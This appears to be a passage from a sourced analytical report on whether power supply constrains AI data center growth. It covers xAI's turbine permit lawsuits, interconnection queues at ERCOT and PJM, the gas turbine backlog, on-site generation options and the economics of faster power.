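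These figures are potential maximums. In its brief, the NAACP calls the plant by far the largest industrial source of nitrogen oxides in the Memphis area, but it is comparing the plant's potential emissions with the actual emissions of the runner-up, which emitted 743 tons in its latest reporting year. The 27 turbines would still have exceeded 743 tons if they ran at little more than 43% of capacity, and a data center needs power around the clock.

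The permanent plant may emit almost 425 tons of nitrogen oxides a year from 1.2 GW, or 0.35 tons per megawatt, compared with 3.5 tons per megawatt for the temporary fleet in December. Most of the difference presumably comes from selective catalytic reduction, an exhaust treatment that can remove over 90% of the nitrogen oxides. Only the 14 smallest of the 33 turbines had suitable controls. xAI could have fitted them to more turbines, since its permit for 15 turbines at the first Memphis site requires this equipment on a model it also uses in Southaven.

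Earthjustice writes that homes stand half a mile from the plant and an elementary school a mile away. The NAACP relies on general research about the pollutants for evidence of health effects, and on sworn statements by residents, who describe worry, lost sleep and changed routines. The American Lung Association gave the counties on both sides of the border an F for ozone in 2026.

xAI disputes that the turbines have harmed the air. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026) summarizes the company's October brief to a federal appeals court. The company points out that regulators have formally designated the area as meeting federal standards for ozone, nitrogen dioxide and fine particles, and it cites monitoring data and modeling that show no violation. It adds that it has already removed nearly a dozen turbines and must retire the rest on a schedule that the state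 can enforce. Under that agreement all of them must be gone by July 2027, according to the brokerage site Webull.

Both sides could be right about the air, because a plant can emit far more than a permit would allow without pushing a whole region over a federal limit. Staying under that limit would not exempt xAI from needing a permit, since the program at issue is meant to stop clean air from getting worse.

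### Where the cases stand

The county proceedings over the first Memphis cluster ended without a decision on whether xAI had broken the law there. The NAACP and another group appealed to the county's air pollution board, which dismissed the appeal as moot by six votes to one in December 2025, according to *Primary documents*.

The NAACP sued over Southaven on 14 April 2026 and asked in May for an order to stop the turbines while the case runs. On 15 June the Justice Department asked the court to let it join the case and to dismiss the suit, submitting a Pentagon declaration that the military relies on xAI's Grok. The court had scheduled a hearing on the NAACP's request for 24 August but postponed it.

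In October Judge Debra Brown ruled twice for the NAACP. She let the federal government join the suit but refused to let it end the case, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). The government filed a new complaint on 23 October asking her to declare that the suit cannot proceed over its objection, according to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026). On 30 October she rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss. She held that the turbines are not mobile sources and that the state regulator's opinion does not bind the court, according to Stan's *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (2026).

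That takes away much of xAI's defense, but it isn't a finding that the company broke the law, as Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) explains. The request for a stop order is still open, and Earthjustice's case page lists no later ruling. Southaven residents have filed a separate proposed class action over the plant's noise, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*. The companies have asked the court to dismiss several of the claims in that suit.

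### Late by Musk's date, early by any other

Epoch AI was right that the site did not have a gigawatt in January, and right about the reason. The date it named also turned out about right. But xAI's missing Musk's date is weak evidence about physical limits. Ordinary lead times are a better comparison, and xAI beat them by a wide margin. It went from buying an empty warehouse to 946 MW of IT power in 15 months. SpaceX's filing gives an industry benchmark of roughly two years to build a site of only 100 MW from scratch, and a large grid connection can take several years. An objection based on those waits would get the verdict "bypassed", since neither the grid nor the permit office got any faster for the first turbines.

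By a rough estimate, the exemption accounts for xAI's whole lead over Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI in getting its first 110,000 chips running. xAI needed eleven weeks from the start of turbine installation to a working cluster, and the permit for the permanent plant took six and a half months. If xAI had waited for that permit before installing anything, and then worked at the same pace, the first cluster would have started at the end of May 2026 instead of in October 2025. That would have been nearly 15 months after xAI bought the warehouse, or about as long as Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI needed.

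A builder who planned for the permit could lose much less time. If xAI had secured the power site and applied for the permit in the week it bought the warehouse, the same wait would have ended in late September 2025, and the cluster could have run by December, about two months later than it did. This assumes that pollution controls arrive on time and that the regulator is as willing as Mississippi's, and either assumption could fail elsewhere. But most of what made Colossus 2 fast, such as the existing building and the rented turbines, does not depend on the exemption.

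It has become riskier for other developers to rely on the same exemption. Other courts don't have to follow Judge Brown's ruling, but developers can no longer assume that a letter from a state agency is enough. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to treat such letters as "important but not conclusive". Few other developers could count on a Pentagon declaration either.

The likely penalty may not deter xAI. The NAACP seeks up to $124,426 a day for each violation, which comes to $45 million a year for one violation and about $1.2 billion if the court counted each of 27 turbines separately. By Cleanview's estimate of revenue per megawatt, 495 MW of AI computing can earn $5 billion or more a year. An order to switch off the turbines would hurt xAI far more than the penalty. The company told the appeals court that Grok "would effectively cease to function" and that it would lose billions of dollars.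 But the turbines have run for more than a year without such an order, and once the last of them is removed in 2027, a ruling against xAI could still cost it money but could no longer slow the site down.

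## The objection that the US grid could not supply AI

xAI got around the grid at two sites, but most companies still plan to plug in. The think tank CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, set out the case that they could not do so fast enough in March 2025. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* calls electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity.

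The argument starts from SemiAnalysis data on individual projects, which suggested that more than 80 GW of data center capacity could open in the United States by 2030. Running it would take over 800 terawatt-hours a year, which alone would raise national demand by about 3% annually after nearly two decades without growth. Nameplate capacity, the most that the country's power plants can produce, had grown from about 1,146 GW in 2010 to 1,318 GW, but planners care about how much they can count on when demand peaks. To estimate that, CSIS applied the ratings that one large grid operator uses: 95% for nuclear, 84% for coal, 78% for gas, 34% for onshore wind and 13% for solar. Replacing a gigawatt of coal with a gigawatt of solar therefore removes about 700 MW at the peak. By this measure, total capacity had stagnated since 2010 and may have fallen. CSIS concluded that the country had effectively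 no spare capacity, so each new gigawatt of data centers would need a matching gigawatt of dependable supply in the same region.

That supply comes slowly. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, CSIS reported waits of up to seven years. A new high-voltage line takes seven to ten years or more, according to *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid*, from the economics newsletter Knowledge Problem.

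CSIS also wrote that the largest cloud companies could not get enough electricity for the chips they already owned. Idle chips would be the most direct evidence for the objection, but CSIS gives no count alongside the claim. Company leaders' remarks are less specific. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta would build bigger clusters if it could get the energy, and NVIDIA's Jensen Huang said that every future data center would be "power-limited", according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026). Both were talking about what they could build, not about chips in storage. OpenAI's Sam Altman, asked what would do most to make more computing available, answered "Electrons", Knowledge Problem reports. These executives know what limits their companies, but they also gain if governments make power cheaper or quicker to get.

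CSIS expected Virginia alone to host 20 GW or more by 2030, and it did not predict that AI would stop growing. Others went further and argued that China would win the AI race by default because it builds power plants faster. The claim that AI growth will stop needs its own evidence, separate from evidence that the grid is slow.

### Why a connection takes years

A developer who wants to connect a data center or a power plant applies to the utility or the grid operator. Engineers add the project to a computer model of the grid at peak demand and look for lines and transformers that would overload. The developer sees what the upgrades would cost and decides whether to continue. If the developer continues, the engineers design the physical connection and estimate its cost. The utility starts building only after the developer signs an agreement. For agreements signed in 2023, the median time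 from request to signature was 34 months, according to Works in Progress. Most of that evidence comes from power plants, but data centers wait in a similar queue.

Much of the delay comes from repeated work. Each study assumes that the projects ahead in the queue will go forward, along with their upgrades. When one drops out, engineers may have to redo the studies for the projects behind it. Works in Progress describes a 242 MW wind farm that was already operating when a restudy raised its upgrade bill from $33.5 million to $99 million. Developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests they have made since 2000. Because applying costs little, some apply before they have a customer, or apply in several places for the same project, and longer waits give them more reason to do so.

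The Texas grid has never served more than 85.5 GW of demand, but large projects have asked to connect several times that much. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, built its study process for a queue of 40 to 50 large projects, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*. It received 198 new requests in the first quarter of 2026 alone. Billo (2026), in *Interconnection and Grid Analysis Update*, a presentation to ERCOT's board that April, put the total at about 410 GW, some 87% of it for data centers. That was 178 GW more than at the end of 2025. ERCOT (2026) told the state senate that the total had reached 474 GW by July.

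Of the 410 GW in the April queue, ERCOT had approved only about 9 GW to switch on and had seen about 3.9 GW, or 0.9%, operating, according to LLI Radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an independent website that compiles ERCOT's reports. An analyst who counted the whole queue as demand would conclude that Texas had to build its grid almost five times over. Many of the remaining requests were too new to have been approved or to be operating, so the share that developers eventually build will be higher, but nobody knows by how much.

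The engineering is also hard. Billo told the board that ERCOT's models of large users had proved too inaccurate to use in studying how those users affect the grid. Computing equipment can disconnect itself during ordinary disturbances, which leaves the grid with a sudden surplus of power. Some data centers' power draw also swings in ways that can damage grid equipment.

To keep one new request from invalidating the studies of projects further along, ERCOT now studies eligible projects above 75 MW together in a batch and divides what the lines can carry among them, as it explains in a June notice (ERCOT, 2026). Under the original schedule for the first group, Batch Zero, developers would learn their allocations in spring 2027. They would then have to post financial security and prove that they control a site, which should remove many speculative projects. ERCOT would publish the final transmission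 plan in fall 2027, and construction of the new lines would follow.

In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott called for an audit of every data center in the queue, and ERCOT delayed Batch Zero (Walton 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). The audit covers more than 400 data centers (Weber 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*), and ERCOT hoped to finish it by December (Walton 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*).

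### Grid headroom and the PJM auction

Connection studies test whether the wires can carry a new load. Planners must also check whether the region has enough power plants. They do this by calculating grid headroom, which is accredited supply minus peak demand and required reserves. Accredited supply counts each plant at the output planners expect when the system is most likely to run short. If headroom is negative, another large user makes the grid less reliable than its standard requires.

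PJM Interconnection, the largest American grid operator, serves 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia. It holds auctions in which power plants commit to being available in a future year. On 17 December 2025 PJM (2025) announced the result for the year beginning in June 2027.

*27/28 BRA Results* (Langbein, 2025) gives the forecast peak as 164,579 MW. PJM wanted a 20% reserve, or 120 MW of installed capacity for every 100 MW of peak demand. It counted each installed megawatt as 0.772 MW on average, so those 120 MW were worth 92.6 MW of accredited capacity. The requirement in the table, which covers peak demand and reserves together, is therefore smaller than the peak itself. The supply figures come from PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026).

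| Item | Accredited MW |
|---|---|
| Bought in the auction | 134,478 |
| Committed by utilities that arrange their own supply | 11,299 |
| Total supply | 145,777 |
| Requirement for peak demand and reserves (0.926 × 164,579) | 152,400 |
| Reduction for customers who cut their use when prices rise | 107 |
| Headroom | about −6,517 |

The resulting reserve margin was 14.4% instead of 20%. According to PJM, this was the first auction to miss the requirement since its auctions began in 2007. The price cap in force accounted for little of the immediate gap, because plants that offered above it totaled only 810 MW. Accepting all of them would still have left PJM about 5,700 MW short.

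PJM sets its target so that supply should fall short about once every ten years. Missing the target raises that risk by some amount, but it does not mean that blackouts are expected. The next auction, in July 2026, went no better. PJM (2026) reported a gap of 6,831 MW for the following year, and the winning bids included just 525 MW from new plants and upgrades.

How long the gap will last depends partly on what caused it. PJM attributes it mainly to data centers, which can add a gigawatt of demand in 12 to 18 months, and says its own queue is no longer the main obstacle. About 57 GW of projects have finished PJM's studies and hold or have been offered connection agreements, but many are held up by local permits, equipment or financing. Since 2020, developers have terminated signed agreements for about 24 GW. This is a fair point about the future, but it does not rule out the old queue as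 a cause of the current gap. According to PJM, a plant opening by June 2027 had probably applied between 2015 and 2021, when the slow process was still in place.

### Epoch AI's case for 100 gigawatts

On the day PJM announced its first shortfall, Epoch AI published a reply to this objection, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025). It argues that American power supply stayed flat for decades because demand did. Real electricity prices barely moved over the last twenty years, but they would probably have risen if customers had been competing for scarce power.

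Epoch AI estimated that American AI data centers would likely need 30 to 80 GW of power by 2030, but assumed 100 GW to make its test of supply harder. It mentioned estimates near 250 GW but doubted them. It then compared the 100 GW with three main sources of power.

| Source | Potential by about 2030 | After Epoch AI's discount |
|---|---|---|
| New gas plants | over 100 GW | about 80 GW |
| New solar | 200 GW, at 40 GW a year | about 40 GW |
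| Data centers that cut their use at peaks | 76 to 126 GW | none applied |

Gas-fired power could come from plants beside the data centers as well as from the grid. Epoch AI also expected companies to pay whatever the power cost. In leading data centers the chips cost about ten times as much as the power, so even if electricity prices tripled, power would still cost much less than the chips. Epoch AI concluded that power shortages would add "months — but not years" to construction.

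The right-hand column and the lower figure for flexible demand add up to 196 GW, nearly twice the assumed need. But the 120 GW of gas and solar would serve every customer in the country, and some of it will replace old plants. Without flexible demand, AI would need five-sixths of that 120 GW. Epoch AI says it does not know what share AI would get, and relies on the industry's ability to outbid other buyers.

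A later study gives lower figures for the grid. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas et al., 2026), a SemiAnalysis study based on 40,000 generating units, forecasts a net gain of barely 15 GW of accredited capacity a year, rising to 20 GW or more by the end of the decade. That is roughly 75 to 100 GW over five years for all users. The study forecasts less than 10 GW of new gas capacity in each of 2026 and 2027 because too few plants are far enough along in construction. It leaves out generators that serve only a data center, so it does not refute Epoch AI's total. But it means that new power plants on the grid cannot supply 100 GW to AI by 2030 unless other customers get almost none of their output.

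### Data centers that cut their use at the peak

Much of the equipment that utilities build for peak demand sits idle the rest of the year. CSIS and Epoch AI can both be right about spare capacity, because CSIS was describing peak hours and Epoch AI was describing the rest. The claim that the grid itself could supply most of the power therefore depends on flexible demand.

The 76 GW figure comes from a study cited by Epoch AI that estimates how much new load the existing grid could take if data centers gave up 0.25% of their annual electricity use. The study spreads the reductions over 85 hours a year, so a site with steady demand would lose about a quarter of its power on average during those hours and none at other times. Giving up 1% would make room for 126 GW. *Bridging the Gap*, a Goldman Sachs article (Long and Lee, 2025), gives the same range, which suggests that it uses the same study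 and is therefore weak independent support.

AI companies can probably tolerate such cuts. Large training runs already stop and restart when chips fail. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that Meta aims for 99% uptime at many of its own AI data centers, which allows nearly 88 hours of complete outage a year. Google has agreed to reduce its load at peak times in Indiana and Tennessee, according to Epoch AI, and xAI accepted a similar condition for its grid connection in Memphis.

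Critics question whether flexibility on this scale would work and who would have to accept it. PJM proposed that data centers could avoid some charges by agreeing to lose power first in an emergency, with compulsory cuts if too few volunteered. Data center companies objected that existing customers faced no such duty, and utilities argued that PJM lacked the authority. PJM wrote in February 2026 that AI companies' claims of flexibility "require further substantiation". More than 90% of data center load in its region is continuous. Epoch AI concedes that the 76 GW may be too optimistic, since nobody has tried flexible demand near that scale.

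Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think most large builders will prefer to generate their own power, which lets them control the schedule. Still, grid operators are starting to offer faster connections in return for flexibility. ERCOT's batch rules let customers connect before all the new lines are ready if ERCOT can cut their power when local lines are overloaded. In July 2026, PJM was preparing a similar plan called "Connect and Manage".

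### A slow grid and a growing industry

The claim that the grid is slow held up. PJM has missed its reserve requirement twice, and the Texas process will not produce a transmission plan before fall 2027. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that a utility will often promise, say, 500 MW for 2027 and later move the date to 2029 because transformers or high-voltage breakers are not available. Grid dates now often slip toward 2030, and many utilities pay no penalty for lateness even when the customer has committed billions of dollars. Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that national headroom was already close to zero in June 2026 and will turn negative by 2027. Some of CSIS's 2025 predictions concern 2030 and can't be judged yet, but nothing since then suggests that CSIS was too pessimistic about the grid.

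The claim that AI growth would stop is harder to score because it usually came without a quantity or a date. As a prediction about the years to 2026, it was wrong. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centers worldwide had about 30 GW of power capacity by the last quarter of 2025, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. In October 2026, it reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Sales figures include any chips waiting in storage, but the record for power at a single site, which counts only chips with power and cooling, has also kept rising.

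The verdict for this period is "outpaced" because most of the growth came through the grid. Even in June 2026, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues found that the grid was serving most American data center load. Some sites that opened in 2024 and 2025 had presumably secured their connections before the rush, and PJM still had reserves to use up, but developers who apply now have neither advantage.

In the same study, SemiAnalysis expects American data center construction to keep accelerating after 2026, with well over half of the new capacity from 2028 running on behind-the-meter power. If that happens, the verdict for those years will be "bypassed", and Epoch AI's estimate of a delay of months will have been right for builders with their own generators but too optimistic for those who waited for the utility. This is still a forecast, though, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International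 AI Safety Report*, still list energy among the bottlenecks that could slow AI progress by 2030. The grid's slowness could stop AI growth only if on-site generation also ran short.

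## The objection that gas turbines were sold out

On-site power usually comes from burning natural gas, and by 2025 that option also looked unavailable. That May, the energy analyst Amory Lovins put the objection bluntly, writing in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* that "gas turbines are sold out for 6+ years" (Lovins, 2025). He estimated that a whole power plant would take four to six years or more, possibly seven or eight, and would often cost twice as much as before. By his figures a data center takes 1.5 to 2.5 years to build, so a company that started the data center and its gas plant together would have a finished building without power for years.

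Lovins thought utilities were exaggerating future demand, and he did not predict that AI would run out of electricity. He used the turbine shortage as an argument for solar, wind and batteries, which developers can install sooner. He argued largely from history. Between 1997 and 2003, power companies ordered more than 225 GW of new American capacity, partly because they expected the internet to need it, and most of it proved unnecessary. Memory of that episode is one reason turbine makers were slow to expand when AI arrived.

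### The queue for large turbines

GE Vernova, General Electric's former power business, dominates the market for large turbines together with Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi. It publishes a combined total of firm orders and slot reservations, which are payments that hold a place in the factory's schedule. That total was 55 GW in mid-2025, a few weeks after Lovins wrote, according to GE Vernova's results for the following quarter. The company reported that the total rose to 83 GW by the end of that year and 122 GW by the end of September 2026. GE Vernova (2026) expects at least 130 GW by the end of 2026.

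GE Vernova planned to ship gas turbines totaling in the high teens of gigawatts in 2026, according to Reportify's *GE Vernova Q4 Earnings Call Highlights*. At 18 GW a year, the 55 GW order book of mid-2025 was about three years' work. Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, reports that by July 2026 the company was taking reservations for 2031 and its rivals were booking four to five years ahead. Six years was therefore about double the real wait for a turbine in May 2025, and still a little too long fourteen months later, after the order book had more than doubled.

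The figure fits a complete power plant much better. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, a SemiAnalysis study (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025), estimates that building, installing and testing a plant with heavy-duty turbines takes 24 to 30 months. Adding a three-year wait for the turbines brings the total to five years or slightly more, which is within the range Lovins gave for plants. With the waits of 2026, the total is about seven years. His mistake was to present a fair estimate for plants as a claim about turbines.

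Manufacturers use "sold out" loosely too. In May 2026 the finance chief of Siemens Energy said that major parts of its business were sold out until 2030 and beyond, according to Bloomberg's *Siemens Energy Sees Data Centers Driving Demand Into 2030s* (2026). A month later S&P Global quoted another executive, who said the company was booked out until fiscal 2028 and that slots for 2029 and 2030 were filling quickly. Siemens Energy also sells grid equipment, which may explain the difference. Manufacturers' order books are also hard to add up because they cover different things. *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026) lists 116 GW for GE Vernova, 69 GW for Siemens Energy and 35 GW for Mitsubishi, but GE Vernova's figure includes reservations and Mitsubishi's covers only large models.

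The makers could have built more factories, but two busts had made them cautious. Pandey and colleagues write that GE shipped more than 60 GW of gas turbines in 2001, just before orders collapsed, and less than 10 GW a year at its low point between 2017 and 2022. In October 2025 GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, saw no justification for exceeding 20 GW a year, Utility Dive reported. By December the company planned to reach 24 GW a year by 2028, according to Energy Central's *GE Vernova expects to end 2025 with an 80-GW gas turbine backlog*. By the following summer it had raised the target to 30 GW a year by 2030, according to Turbomachinery International (2026). Planned output rose by half in nine months, though little of the increase will reach customers before 2028.

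Martucci reports that data centers account for only about a fifth of GE Vernova's 116 GW. The rest is for utilities and other traditional customers, who mostly want large, efficient machines that will run for decades. AI companies had less reason to insist on such machines.

### What builders bought instead

Large turbines are slow to make because their blades spin in gas hot enough to soften ordinary metal. Each blade is cast as a single crystal of nickel alloy. Four companies do nearly all of this casting in the West, and they also supply jet engine makers. The core of a large turbine weighs 300 to 500 tons, so it travels by special barge, rail car or trailer. Each substitute avoids some of these problems.

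Jet-derived turbines, or aeroderivatives, are aircraft engines adapted to drive generators on the ground. They reach full power in five to ten minutes and arrive on ordinary trucks. But they still need blades that are hard to make, so buyers soon had to wait for them too and began looking for unusual suppliers. The American company ProEnergy rebuilds engine cores from Boeing 747s. Boom Supersonic, which is developing a supersonic airliner and had never sold a power product, took a $1.25 billion order from the data center developer Crusoe, according to Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid*. Boom was still testing the engine in December 2025.

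Small industrial turbines work the same way but are designed for use on land. They run cooler, which makes them cheaper to service, and take about 20 minutes to reach full power. xAI rented some for its Memphis clusters.

Piston engines burn gas in cylinders, as a car engine burns gasoline. They run at about 600 to 700°C, so factories can make most of the parts from cast iron, steel and aluminum. The smaller, faster ones are closely related to the emergency diesel generators that data centers already have, and the larger, slower ones are essentially ship engines. Utilities rarely buy piston engines, so AI companies face less competition for them.

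Fuel cells make electricity from natural gas without burning it. Oxygen ions pass through a ceramic layer and combine with hydrogen from the gas. This also produces water and carbon dioxide, but very little of the pollution that makes air permits difficult to get. Nearly all the orders go to Bloom Energy.

The estimates in the table are from Pandey and colleagues (December 2025), except for two in the first row. The size of a large turbine comes from a later SemiAnalysis study. The cost is an analyst's figure for American orders that Strazik called "a practical illustration of where the market is today".

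| Generator | Unit size | Cost per kW | Lead time | Installation | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large turbine, for comparison | about 400 MW | about $2,500 | 3–4 years | 24–30 months | Slow, and needs a very large backup |
| Jet-derived turbine | 30–60 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months | 2–4 weeks | Factories heavily booked; wastes fuel at part load |
| Small industrial turbine | 5–50 MW | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months | weeks if truck-mounted | Less efficient and slower to start |
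| Fast piston engine | 3–5 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months | weeks if truck-mounted | Hundreds of machines to maintain |
| Slow piston engine | 7–20 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months | up to 10 months | Heavy |
| Fuel cell | 0.3 MW | $3,000–4,000 | depends on Bloom's output, planned at 2 GW a year by the end of 2026 | weeks | Price; cells last only 5–6 years |

Most of these machines can be running within two or three years of the order, roughly the time it takes to build the data center. Except for fuel cells, they also cost no more to buy than a large plant, but they cost more to run. A large plant usually captures its exhaust heat to drive a second turbine with steam, and so gets 50% to 80% more electricity from the same gas than a simple turbine does. Maintenance also adds to the running costs. A plant with 500 engines that each need minor service every 2,000 hours has to carry out about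 40 services a week.

An off-grid plant also needs spare generators to match the American grid, which is available about 99.93% of the time, or all but about six hours a year. For a site that draws 200 MW, Pandey and colleagues suggest 26 engines of 11 MW or nine jet-derived turbines of 30 MW, about 40% more capacity than the site uses. With 400 MW turbines, a single spare would have twice the capacity the site uses.

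A plant that the energy company Williams is building for Meta in Ohio shows the compromises buyers would accept. It needs to deliver 200 MW and has 30 machines of four different models, which makes it harder to maintain than a plant with a single model. Pandey and colleagues infer that Williams took the machines it could get on time.

Lovins was right that developers would not wait for large gas plants, but they mostly did not choose the alternative he recommended. Cleanview identified 46 American data centers, with 56 GW of planned capacity, that intend to generate their own power. About three-quarters of the equipment it could trace runs on gas, and almost none of the developers planned to build renewables in the short term, even when their press releases mentioned them. Crusoe is an exception. At a small site in Nevada, it runs computers on 12 MW of solar panels and used car batteries,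 with the grid as backup. Crusoe reports 99.2% availability over seven months, which is good for a first attempt but would mean about 70 hours of outage in a full year.

### What earlier power is worth

Another SemiAnalysis study, *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), puts the cost of a stand-alone plant for 1 GW of IT power at about $5 billion. It compares this with revenue of up to $100 billion a year, at gross margins above 90%. At the upper revenue figure, the plant would pay for itself in about 20 days. Nine months earlier, Pandey and colleagues had used revenue of $10 billion to $12 billion a year, which gives a payback period of five or six months, ignoring running costs.

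Growth alone does not explain the gap between the two revenue figures, because they measure different businesses. The lower figure is what a cloud company earns by renting out chips, and the higher is what an AI developer can earn by selling access to its models. The higher figure assumes that the whole gigawatt serves paying customers and none of it is used to train new models, which earns nothing directly.

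To see how much depends on these figures, suppose a company can either build its own plant or wait for the grid. The plant is worth building if

revenue per year × share kept after running costs × years gained > extra cost of the plant.

In the table, the full $5 billion counts as extra cost and the company keeps half its revenue after running costs, a much smaller share than Holbrook and colleagues assume.

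| Yearly revenue per GW | Kept from power six months earlier | Kept from power two years earlier |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $25 billion | $100 billion |
| $11 billion | $2.8 billion | $11 billion |
| $5 billion | $1.3 billion | $5 billion |
| $2 billion | $0.5 billion | $2 billion |

At $100 billion in annual revenue, the plant is clearly worth building, and a two-year gain would still clearly justify it if revenue were a tenth of that. At $11 billion, a two-year gain covers the cost twice over, but a six-month gain covers only about half of it. At $5 billion, a company that gains two years breaks even. If the wait for the grid is five years longer than the wait for engines, the break-even revenue falls to $2 billion.

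These sums leave out the cost of the chips, which is reasonable for a company whose chips would otherwise sit in storage losing value. A company that could put off buying them would lose only the profit left after paying for them. If that profit is a tenth of revenue, a two-year gain at $11 billion a year is worth $2.2 billion, less than the plant's $5 billion cost. That $5 billion probably overstates the extra cost, though, because the generators can replace the usual backup diesels once the grid connection arrives.

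Estimates can also overstate the gain by misjudging the size of the site. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. electricity grid stretches thin* estimates that xAI could have earned $3 billion to $4 billion in the four months before its Memphis substation opened. A full gigawatt would earn that much in four months at $10 billion to $12 billion a year, but the substation supplied only 150 MW.

Resale prices for places in the turbine queue give some evidence of what buyers think speed is worth. The resale market grew partly because speculators reserved turbines without having a site for them. Buyers in this market typically get delivery within about two years instead of five. In the clearest public example that Holbrook and colleagues found, the buyer paid 16% above the original price, or 46% counting all costs. That premium is substantial, but the seller could have asked for far more if getting power three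 years earlier were really worth hundreds of billions of dollars per gigawatt. The buyer may have doubted the revenue figures or had engines as a cheaper alternative, but one sale isn't enough to tell which.

### Orders and deliveries

Manufacturers outside the big three responded quickly. In December 2025, Pandey and colleagues counted 12 suppliers with more than 400 MW each in American data center orders. By September 2026, Holbrook and colleagues counted 22 suppliers with orders of several hundred megawatts. They put firm orders for on-site AI power at 75 GW, including about 20 GW placed in the second quarter of 2026. Google, which had been the most reluctant of the large companies, ordered 930 MW of jet-derived turbines for one campus.

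The same study forecasts that on-site plants will be powering about 3 GW of computing in the United States by the end of 2026, though elsewhere it describes the 3 GW as already running. That figure measures IT power, while the 75 GW that companies have ordered measures generator capacity. One Texas campus is installing 2.3 GW of engines for 1.4 GW of IT power. At that ratio, 3 GW of computing needs about 5 GW of generators, or roughly a fifteenth of the amount ordered.

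SemiAnalysis sells the data behind these counts to investors and has championed on-site gas since 2025, so its figures need an outside check. GE Vernova's share for data centers is about 23 GW, including reservations and customers abroad. Cleanview used permits and equipment deals to trace about 23 GW of gas equipment for data centers, mostly at projects announced in 2025. Martos counted 16.9 GW of gas plants under construction for data centers in mid-2026. These figures overlap and use different definitions, so they cannot confirm the 75 GW. They do make orders in the tens of gigawatts believable, and they suggest that less than a quarter of the equipment SemiAnalysis counts was for plants already under construction.

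The first obstacle for the others is financing. A developer could once join the queue for a gigawatt of grid power for a few million dollars at most, while an on-site plant costs billions. Lenders want a signed customer before they commit. The customer wants a believable schedule, which the developer cannot offer without using the lenders' money to pay equipment deposits.

A gas plant that could emit more than 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year usually needs a full federal review for its air permit, which can add years. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that even with good pollution controls, a plant running around the clock reaches that threshold at about 259 MW. Fuel cells stay below it more easily, and permit trouble has pushed some projects toward them, including Nebius's site in New Jersey and an Oracle campus in New Mexico. But a permit alone is little evidence that a plant will be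 built. In Texas, the developer of a proposed 560 MW fuel cell plant paid a $900 fee and had authorization within four weeks, without having to show a tenant, financing or a gas supply.

Gas supply is a separate problem, because a pipeline near the site may have no spare capacity. The developer of the Nexus Hubbard campus applied for a permit for 5,230 MW of generators but has contracted for enough gas to run only about 750 MW. Even with gas and generators in place, a plant must compete with the data center next door for transformers, switchgear and electricians. SemiAnalysis estimates that American data center construction will be short of 288,000 workers in 2027.

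A plant without a grid connection must also absorb the power swings of AI training by itself, with flywheels or with batteries like xAI's in Memphis. Fuel cells also may not supply enough current to trip a circuit breaker during a short circuit. Engines and turbines supply five to ten times their normal current when one occurs, but the electronics in fuel cells and batteries limit the surge to twice the normal current at most. Engineers can add equipment to fix this, but nobody has yet done so at the scale of a gigawatt.

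### Bypassed, on a small scale so far

The verdict is "bypassed" for data centers that needed power by 2026. Large turbines were scarce when Lovins wrote and became scarcer, but builders powered their computers with smaller machines. His claim was wrong about small turbines in 2025, when buyers could get them in one to three years.

It is still unclear whether the objection will hold in later years. Substitutes for turbines help only while their own wait times are shorter than a data center's construction time, and Holbrook and colleagues report that the first free slots for turbines are now past 2030. They expect piston engines to fill much of the gap. INNIO, which makes the engines for the Texas campus, could build 3.5 GW of them a year in 2025 and wants to reach about 10 GW by 2030, and Caterpillar is nearly tripling its output of large engines from the 2024 level. Even at its planned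 2030 rate, INNIO would need more than seven years to build 75 GW, so most of what AI companies have ordered depends on many suppliers expanding at the same time.

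## Three Stargate sites with different outcomes

xAI's clusters are hard to compare with other projects because few companies would run a power plant on the legal terms xAI accepted in Mississippi. OpenAI's Stargate program allows a closer comparison. At its sites in Abilene and Shackelford County, Texas, and in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, OpenAI is the customer and Oracle owns the chips. Abilene has been running since 2025, and Shackelford was about to start in September 2026. The New Mexico site, Project Jupiter, was still waiting in October for an air permit and a gas pipeline.

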